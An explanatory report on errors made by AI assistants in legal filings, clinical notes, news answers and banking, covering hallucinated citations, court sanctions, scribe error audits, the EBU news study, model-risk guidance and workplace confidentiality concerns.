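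Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing, and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to track every fake citation.

Only some of the 2,184 entries involve lawyers who were punished. Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October and found that 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of those 587, only 116 carried a professional sanction, and many of the others ended in a warning or an order to explain.

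The total grew nearly nineteenfold in under 17 months, for at least three reasons. More people used assistants to draft filings. Judges and opposing lawyers learned to look for fabricated citations. In 2023 Avianca's lawyers were puzzled when they could not find a cited case, but when an English judge could not find a quoted rule in 2026, he wrote that he first suspected an AI hallucination. Charlotin also got better at finding decisions, through readers' referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The data cannot show how much each factor contributed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed unchallenged. Westlaw and Lexis provide a rough check on the scale, because their editors attach warnings to decisions that discuss fake citations. In early June 2026 Lexis had 889 such decisions and Westlaw had 797, compared with 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database.

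The most recent figures, reported by Robert, show cases falling from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which is consistent with the test results for models over the same year.

Some of the fall probably reflects delays in finding rulings. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, only 117 decisions date from since 1 October, so at least 33 of the new entries were older rulings that Charlotin had only just found. The counts for recent quarters will therefore keep rising for a while. But at its pace so far, the fourth quarter would end at about 200 decisions, and late finds would have to nearly double that to match the third, so a real decline seems more likely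 than not.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is fair if the comparison is with all litigation, but to judge the tools, the cases should be compared with the filings that lawyers and litigants drafted with AI.

### Do small firms make more of these errors?

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to find out which US lawyers were getting caught. She read the court orders in the 114 US cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers or paralegals, and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the sample contained 129 firms, including two government offices. Half were solo practitioners and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 were larger, two of them with more than 1,000 lawyers.

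The 90% share for small practices partly reflects the fact that most US law practices are small. The American Bar Foundation found that about three-quarters of lawyers in private practice worked in firms of 20 or fewer lawyers in 2005. Small practices supplied 116 of the 127 private firms in the sample, and larger firms supplied 11. If the 2005 proportion still roughly holds, a lawyer in a small practice was three to four times as likely to appear in the sample as one in a larger firm. The raw counts alone suggest a ratio of more than ten to one.

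The remaining gap may have causes other than carelessness among small-firm lawyers. Many lawyers at large firms work on deals and never file in court. Large firms also have junior staff and librarians who can check citations before a brief is filed, while Pfefferkorn describes solo practitioners as short of time and support. That shortage makes an assistant most appealing to the lawyers who are least able to check its output.

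Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. The proportion was almost the same in Vaquill AI's larger count a year later, at about 57 of 117 entries. ChatGPT's share mostly reflects how many people use it and does not show that it invents more cases than its rivals. Products sold specifically to lawyers appeared in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries.

Pfefferkorn left out a bigger group, the 160 US cases in which people represented themselves. These people cannot pay for a lawyer or a legal database, and no bar association trains them. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classed 64% of entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear.

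### Large institutions with policies in place

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a motion with about three dozen errors. Some were clerical, but others were invented citations and passages that did not appear in the cases cited. Lawyers at an opposing firm found the errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. In its letter of apology, excerpted in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm said it had comprehensive policies and training requirements.

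The fullest account of how an error gets through a large firm is an English judgment, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026). In March 2026 the international law firm Pinsent Masons filed a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to colleagues. The draft order would also have released the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. The court asked what power it had to grant that release, a point on which the law is unclear. Pinsent Masons replied that the "express power" was in rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, and quoted the rule.

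The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply to replace an administrator. Mullen checked the official legislation website and a practitioners' textbook, then searched the insolvency rules for phrases from the quotation and found none. When the court asked for an explanation, the firm wrote that the passage was a "summary conclusion", not intended as a direct quotation. Mullen called this impossible to accept, because the first letter had introduced the words with "provides as follows".

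A junior lawyer had used AI for both letters, including the one that explained the first mistake, according to the Law Gazette. Mullen found that the junior had almost entirely outsourced the thinking to the program, and that a solicitor and a partner had failed to supervise. The transcript that the firm gave the court includes a warning from the assistant that it was "not fully confident" of the exact wording and that the lawyer should verify it, AI Directory reports. The letter sent to the court omitted this warning. Training a model to express uncertainty helps only if the user acts on the warning or passes it on.

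Two such failures at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, came to light within about three months. In July 2026 the CPS admitted citing two non-existent cases in an extradition appeal. It accepted that AI might have been the immediate source but said the "operative cause" was human error and the incident was isolated, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).

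Then in October the High Court considered a challenge to the prosecution of a child over an alleged offence when he was 11. A senior prosecutor's written record of the decision to continue had cited *R v J*, a 2024 appeal ruling that does not exist, three times. She said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but found that the error made no difference to the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The judgment does not explain where the citation came from, but *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Guardian understood the source to be an AI answer to an internet search. If so, a ban on chatbots would not have prevented the error.

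The prosecutor wrote the record in April, three months before the CPS's admission in July, so the second case does not show that the CPS ignored the first. The fake stayed in the file until the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October and the child's lawyers found the problem. The CPS said afterwards that it had strict rules requiring a person to check AI results, and that it had reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report.

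Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025, and his tracker reached 100 entries in late October 2026. The entries cover the whole United Kingdom, include suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and may not all be separate judgments. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that a narrower search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Both counts depend on published judgments, and many lower-court rulings are never published.

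One of the Bureau's cases involved a witness statement rather than citations. A police officer gave Microsoft Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it let the four-year sentence stand.

### Are legal research tools safer?

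Legal research software vendors offered retrieval from real case databases as the remedy, and several advertised their results as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. They found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the legal questions in the study. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

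Those rates describe products built on models more than two years old, and leading models have since become much more accurate. More recent evidence comes from court orders, which can show that failures still happen but not how often. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool. Two of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database at the end of May named Fastcase, another legal research service.

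Vendors seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared their past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

### How courts respond

Judges already had the power to punish false filings, because a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents. Most penalties have been small. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000. Judges tend to impose larger penalties when lawyers respond badly to being caught.

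| Case | Penalty | Lawyers' conduct after the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | $5,000 | Made false and misleading statements to the court |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest in the US lawyer entries | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law attached to them |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming with the court |
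| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing |

(All from Vaquill AI's summaries of the orders. Dollar figures can include the other side's legal fees.)

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that candour might have led to a lighter penalty. That gives lawyers a reason to admit fabricated citations quickly, so others don't have to search for them. It may do less to make lawyers check their work in the first place, since one who expects a small fine and a chance to apologise has less reason to spend an hour checking citations.

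Some courts have added rules about AI. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". An interviewee in TechNewsWorld said that more than 300 federal judges have their own orders or local rules on AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate for all filings but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required one for two years, but only from the firm it had sanctioned in *Lnu*.

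Requiring a certificate could make a busy lawyer stop at the right moment and make people without a lawyer aware of a duty they may not know they have. The objection is that lawyers already have this duty. Pfefferkorn favours wider certification but expects some lawyers to sign and then file fake cases anyway. A rule like Florida's at least covers every citation, regardless of which tool produced it.

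English courts rely more on the professional regulator. In the leading case, *Ayinde*, the High Court said in June 2025 that judges should usually refer lawyers who cite false cases to the regulator, and should consider other sanctions up to involving the police. Later judges have looked closely at who was at fault. One ordered a firm to pay wasted costs but did not separately refer its solicitor, because administrative staff had put the false material before the court, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. Another referred two solicitors and their firm to the regulator but declined to start contempt proceedings, for lack of evidence that they knew the material was false, Solicitor News reports. Mullen made no referral because Pinsent Masons had already reported itself. He treated publication of his judgment as a "public admonishment", according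 to Global Legal Post's *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer*.

Two US federal judges withdrew AI-assisted opinions after lawyers pointed out hallucinated citations in them, according to TechNewsWorld. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in a case that Charlotin lists under both "lawyer" and "judge".

### Consulting reports

No opposing lawyer or judge checks a consultant's report, so errors usually come out after publication, if an outside reader happens to know the field.

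In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book that does not exist. The review also cited non-existent academic papers and included an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

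The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation. His objection has some force, because when a firm deletes a reference but keeps the conclusion, a client cannot easily tell whether other evidence supports the conclusion or the reference was included only for show. The judge in *Couvrette* refused to accept this kind of correction from lawyers and called it a coverup.

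Deloitte's Canadian firm faced similar complaints in November 2025 over a health workforce plan that had cost Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million. It too stood by its recommendations. It said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations.

Reports by two other Big Four firms, KPMG and PwC, came under scrutiny for fabricated material in June and July 2026. GPTZero, which made many of the findings in consulting reports, sells software that detects AI-written text and fake references, so it profits from the publicity. This incentive matters less for individual findings, which anyone can check by looking for the cited paper, than for claims about how common the problem is, because the company chooses which reports to examine and which results to announce.

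### Why references are caught more often than reasoning

A reader can check whether a reference exists without understanding the argument it supports, and in litigation the other side has a paid lawyer with a strong reason to do so.

A real case cited for a point it doesn't support, like the misleading links that retrieval can produce, is harder to catch than a fabricated case. It passes a routine citation check, and a skim may confirm that it concerns the right area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. A flawed inference from correctly described cases is even harder to catch, because lawyers often disagree about inferences and a bad one looks like ordinary advocacy.

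Charlotin's entries show the effect of this difference. Of the 50 newest at the end of May 2026, 48 specify the kind of fault, and 42 of those include something fabricated, usually a case. Misrepresented law appears in 28, but 27 of those also involve an invented source or a false quotation. This is probably because an invented item prompts somebody to read the rest of the filing closely, while filings without one seldom get that reading, so misrepresentations in them go unnoticed.

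Uneven detection could distort the record of citation errors. Suppose that 100 filings cite an invented case and 300 misdescribe a real one. If courts and opponents catch 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the record will contain 80 invented cases and 30 misdescriptions. Invented cases would look like the main problem even though misdescriptions were three times as common.

Errors may already be shifting from invented cases to false quotations and misstatements of law. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes this form (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Automated citation checkers will probably speed up the shift, since they remove the invented cases that used to alert readers to the other errors. A lawyer can also remove signs of fabrication by hand. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in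 which a lawyer took the quotation marks off fabricated quotations and left the false statements of law in the brief.

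## Errors and checking in medicine, news and finance

Clinical notes, phone news alerts and the minutes of bank meetings do not cite sources, so readers cannot find mistakes in them by looking up references. They also have no opposing lawyer reading them for faults. Someone will catch an error only if they know what the text should contain and have a reason to look.

### Clinical notes

An *AI scribe* drafts the record of a medical visit. It records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note. The clinician edits and signs the note, and other clinicians later rely on it.

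Both the transcription and the summary can contain errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where the software transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), an error any doctor would notice. The clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about their cancer history. That error is more dangerous because it looks like a normal instruction.

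Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the most detailed error rates. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California volunteered to use a scribe. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians graded 356 of their own. They looked for four faults:

- *omissions*, meaning information the physician would have included
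- *hallucinations*, meaning information that nobody had discussed
- *accidental inclusions*, meaning things said in the visit but recorded wrongly, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's
- *bias*, meaning content that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients

The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Fault | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 (serious) | Serious share of affected drafts |
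|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | too few to say |

About a third of the drafts had at least one fault, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had a serious one. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. At the 5.3% rate, the whole pilot would have produced about 400 drafts with a serious error in two months. Omissions were the most common fault, but hallucinations were twice as likely to be serious.

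That scribe's true error rates were probably higher. Physicians could find omissions only by remembering what the patient said, and they typically graded drafts about four hours after the visit. The totals also seem to leave out errors rated 0, although the examples for that rating include advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave. Newer scribes may do better, since their models have improved since 2024.

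The scribe's vendor also measured how much physicians changed the drafts, using 960 notes from the pilot. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual averages ranged from 2% of words changed to 69%. Two-thirds of the graded drafts needed no correction, so leaving a note untouched doesn't necessarily mean the physician reviewed it carelessly. Most edits must have been matters of style or detail, which makes the amount of editing a poor measure of whether a physician found the errors.

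### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribe vendors for healthcare providers to buy from. Evaluators tested the products on simulated visits, and every product made at least one error. Nine hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The province still approved all 20 vendors, although 11 had submitted no independent security audit or certification and five had not supplied the required threat and privacy assessments.

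These figures count products that failed at least once, so they can't be compared with the UC Davis rates, which count notes. A scribe that hallucinates in one visit out of a hundred and one that does so in every visit would both be among the nine if the test caught them.

Canadian physicians objected that the test ignored their duty to review each note before signing it. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) quotes Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped build a scribe, who added that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had become far more accurate. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), however, says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

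The objection about review is fair, but the errors that affect patients are those that remain after review. Neither the Ontario test nor the UC Davis audit, which graded drafts, measured those errors.

To prevent errors at the source, Li repeats key details back to patients, and other physicians spell out drug names or say both the brand and generic names. This helps the software recognize speech correctly, but does less to stop a model from leaving out details it recognized.

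### Time saved and harm to patients

The best evidence on whether AI scribes save time comes from randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the rival tool Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

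Nabla saved little time in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut 41 seconds from the average note, while the control group cut 18. The difference is 23 seconds a note, or under eight minutes a day for a physician who writes 20 notes. Physicians used Nabla in only about 30% of visits, so if the averages cover all their visits, the saving on notes the scribe drafted would be larger.

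Other studies found somewhat larger time savings. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports on a trial that introduced the scribe to groups of clinicians at randomly chosen times. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, with no loss of note quality. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, in which scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours.

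Clinicians often report less burnout as well. The five-centre study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said that the modest time savings were unlikely to explain this fully (Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*). Another plausible reason is that doctors can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, the benefit that several physicians Glauser interviewed valued most.

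Evidence on harm is much more limited. Taylor and colleagues recorded *potential* harm, as judged by the physician who was about to fix the error. The UCLA trial came closer to measuring actual harm. Its physicians reported one mild safety event and said that clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, occurred "occasionally". The trial's usage figures imply that the two scribes drafted notes for about 15,000 visits. At the UC Davis rate, around 800 of those drafts would have contained a potentially serious error.

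Several things could explain why the trial recorded only one mild event from 800 such drafts. The physicians may have corrected nearly all of them. Some of the errors may have been harmless, or may have caused harm that occurred after the two months ended or that nobody traced back to the note. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and only a much larger one could detect a small rise in rare but serious injuries.

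Medical notes written without AI also contain errors, so a fair evaluation compares AI-written notes with notes produced in other ways. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared an AI scribe with human scribes. The AI's notes received similar quality scores to the human scribes' notes for adult patients but lower scores for children, and physicians had to add more text themselves when they used the AI.

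### How accurately assistants report the news

The largest study in journalism, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested assistants used by the public. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In each prompt, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

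271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. They rated each point "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Journalists went by the facts on the day of the answer, so later changes to a story did not affect the grade.

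Forty-five percent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, for example, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting. The link it gave led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

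An answer with no direct source counted as having a significant sourcing problem even if every word was true, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Without Gemini, the figure would be about 34%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
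| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

(The last column follows from the counts in the EBU's appendix and leaves out the separate question about quotes.)

The assistant with by far the worst overall score was slightly more factually accurate than the other three. Its main fault was that readers could not verify what it wrote, which is still serious in news, where the source is often a reader's only way to judge a claim.

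The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because assistants draw readers away from their sites, which could bias the grading. Project teams limited this risk somewhat by rechecking whether the evidence supported each significant issue. This step removes harsh grades more often than it finds errors the journalists missed. The choice of questions also reduces the concern about bias, since they came from real searches and many were simple. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing.

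Among answers that the BBC graded, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the later, larger study. Some of that drop may come from easier questions, since the organisers of the larger study had to choose questions further ahead and so included fewer fast-moving stories. The share of questions that assistants refused also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, which may partly reflect more guessing.

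The results are now old. ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o, which is several generations behind today's models. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the same figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Chatbots did better in a newer but narrower test. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions built on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots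 mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are not directly comparable with the EBU study's, because rejecting a known falsehood is a different skill from reporting a developing story with correct sources. The poor result for search summaries still matters because so many people read them.

### Apple's news summaries

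Readers can also encounter AI-written news without asking a question. In late 2024, Apple released an operating-system update that let recent iPhones condense a stack of notifications into a line or two. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, treated news alerts like any other message. In December, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself, which the BBC had never reported.

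The BBC complained, further errors followed, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The original error was a faithfulness hallucination, of the kind that tests on summaries measure, and it was worse because it appeared beside the BBC's logo. The BBC had not chosen the tool and could not review its output, because the software wrote each summary on the user's phone from the alerts received there. The BBC could learn of an error only if a reader noticed it and sent a screenshot.

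A publisher can lose readers' trust because of an error it had no part in. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and those readers have little reason to open the original.

### Finance and the rules for models

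Banks use assistants for ordinary office work and for some tasks of their own. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, describes meeting minutes, summaries of internal procedures, and software that turns a client's chat message into a structured trade request. In one of his examples, a client asks for an option on Apple, Amazon and Microsoft shares in a message that ends "3.5, 1500K". A trader would understand this as:

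**payoff = $1,500,000 × (return of the best share − 3.5%), or zero if that is negative**

If the best share rises by 10%, the option pays $1,500,000 × 6.5% = $97,500. An assistant that read the bare "3.5" as 350% would record an option that almost never pays. Someone would probably notice the error, because the bank's pricing software would value the option at close to zero and the client would see the wrong terms. There are no such checks for minutes that leave out a compliance officer's objection. Shen points out that minutes sometimes serve as evidence for regulators and auditors, so the omission could matter long after the meeting.

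Banks already have a discipline, *model risk management*, for dealing with software that might be wrong. It developed around statistical models, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. US supervisors set out their expectations in 2011 in SR 11-7, which many discussions of AI in banking still cite. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026.

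Under the new guidance, model development generally begins with a clear statement of what the model is for. Experts independent enough to object then test whether it performs as expected for that use, usually before the bank relies on it. Afterwards, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default and 320 do, the bank knows that something is wrong and can recalibrate the model. Extending the model to a new use calls for new analysis.

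A general-purpose assistant fits this procedure badly:

- It has no single stated use, and a test on summaries of loan files says little about how well it answers complaints.
- Much of its output has no later outcome to compare with. A loan either defaults or does not, but nothing happens afterwards that reveals whether a summary was complete.
- The bank usually rents the model from a developer, which may not share its training data or methods and can replace the model with a newer version after the bank has tested it.

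A footnote in the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their existing risk management to decide what controls such tools need. Much of an AI assistant's work would be out of scope anyway, because the guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates.

The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of generative AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

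One argument for the exclusion is that rules written for credit models might have pushed banks to formally validate every use of an assistant with tests that reveal little. But the exclusion also means that the most detailed US guidance on checking models does not cover a technology that most finance workers already use. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to answer the hardest questions themselves.

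Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority uses a broader definition of a model, which includes qualitative as well as quantitative output and so can cover text. The definition is part of its principles on model risk, which took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms already used AI, and foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of reported uses. The survey covered use and governance but not how often the tools were wrong, so finance has nothing comparable to the UC Davis audit or the EBU study.

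### Comparing the three industries

| Text | Typical mistake | Who is best placed to notice | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Missing symptom, wrong medication | The clinician, while the visit is fresh | Wrong or delayed treatment |
| News answer or alert | Claim that the source does not support | A reader who opens the source | A misled reader, and lost trust in the publisher |
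| Trade request | Wrong number | The client or the pricing desk | Money, usually soon |
| Bank minutes or file summary | Missing point | Someone who attended or read the file | A missed duty, perhaps found years later |

News errors are the easiest for an outsider to check because the original report is usually public and easy to find. One error normally does little harm, though it can do a lot when the story concerns health or a war, and a popular assistant can repeat the same mistake to many people. In finance, the other party to a trade tends to notice a wrong number because their money depends on it. Internal text has no counterparty to check it, so its errors may be about as hard to see as those in a clinical note.

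Medicine is the most troubling case because its most common error, an omission, leaves nothing suspicious on the page, and the patient it harms may never read the note. The clinician reviewing the note is at least well informed and was in the room. The recording would be a better check than memory, but replaying a 15-minute visit would take as much time as Nabla saved on nearly forty notes in the UCLA trial. A clinic could instead compare a small random sample of signed notes with their recordings to see how many errors remain after review.

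## Ethical concerns other than factual error

An AI assistant that never made a factual error would still raise ethical questions. For example, a clinic whose AI scribe wrote perfect notes would still have to decide who may read the recordings of visits and whether to tell patients that software wrote the notes. Five such concerns come up often in workplaces: confidentiality, unequal treatment, disclosure, loss of skill, and the use of other people's work to train the models. A measure that helps with one of these concerns can make another worse.

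### Confidentiality

Information given in confidence should reach only the people its owner agreed to tell. Staff break this rule when they paste private material into an outside AI tool. The text goes to the developer's servers, and on a consumer account the developer may store it, have its employees read it to check for misuse, and train later models on it. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts.

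Entering confidential data into a generative AI tool can breach confidence even if the data never leaks. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical staff in several Australian hospitals who put patient data into ChatGPT to write clinical reports. The patients had not consented, which is an ethical problem even if the reports were accurate.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the largest survey on this, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Among employees who used AI for work, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. TechInformed gives uploading sensitive information to public tools as one example, but the 44% covers every kind of breach, so it does not show how many employees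 did this. The survey ended in January 2025, and more employees probably have an approved tool now.

Employers can reduce the risk by paying for business accounts, since developers generally don't train on data from these accounts by default. Clear rules may help too. Around the start of 2024, Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work and found that they knew little about how it stores and processes data. People whose employers had a policy knew more and used the tool for a wider range of tasks. This association doesn't show that policies caused the difference, because careful employers may also hire careful people.

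An AI assistant can expose private material within a company even if nothing leaves it. Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on anything the user has permission to open, and years of careless sharing often leave users with more access than anyone intended. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the example of a finance analyst who always had access to a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it, and now sees its contents in Copilot's answer to a question. Concentric AI, a data security company, found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025). The count comes from Concentric AI's own customers and does not show how many records reached people who should not have seen them.

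Petri's article attributes the problem, which is certainly older than AI assistants, to old permissions. In February 2024 an employee of the University of Agder in Norway found personal data in Teams folders that all staff could open. The data protection authority dated the violation to August 2018 and fined the university NKr 150,000, according to Global Relay's *Norwegian university fined for GDPR violations when using Microsoft Teams*. This exposure did not require an AI assistant, but an assistant that searches everything in seconds removes the partial protection that files had when they were hard to find.

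Correct permissions are not always enough either. In January 2026 customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even where they had set a policy to block this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault to a bug affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to DIGIT, Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That may be true, but customers had applied the labels to keep the assistant away from those emails.

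### Unequal treatment

A model treats people unequally if it gives them different results because of a trait that should not matter, such as race or sex. Tests of factual accuracy don't detect this, because a recommendation like "invite this applicant to interview" is neither true nor false. Researchers look for unequal treatment by giving a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

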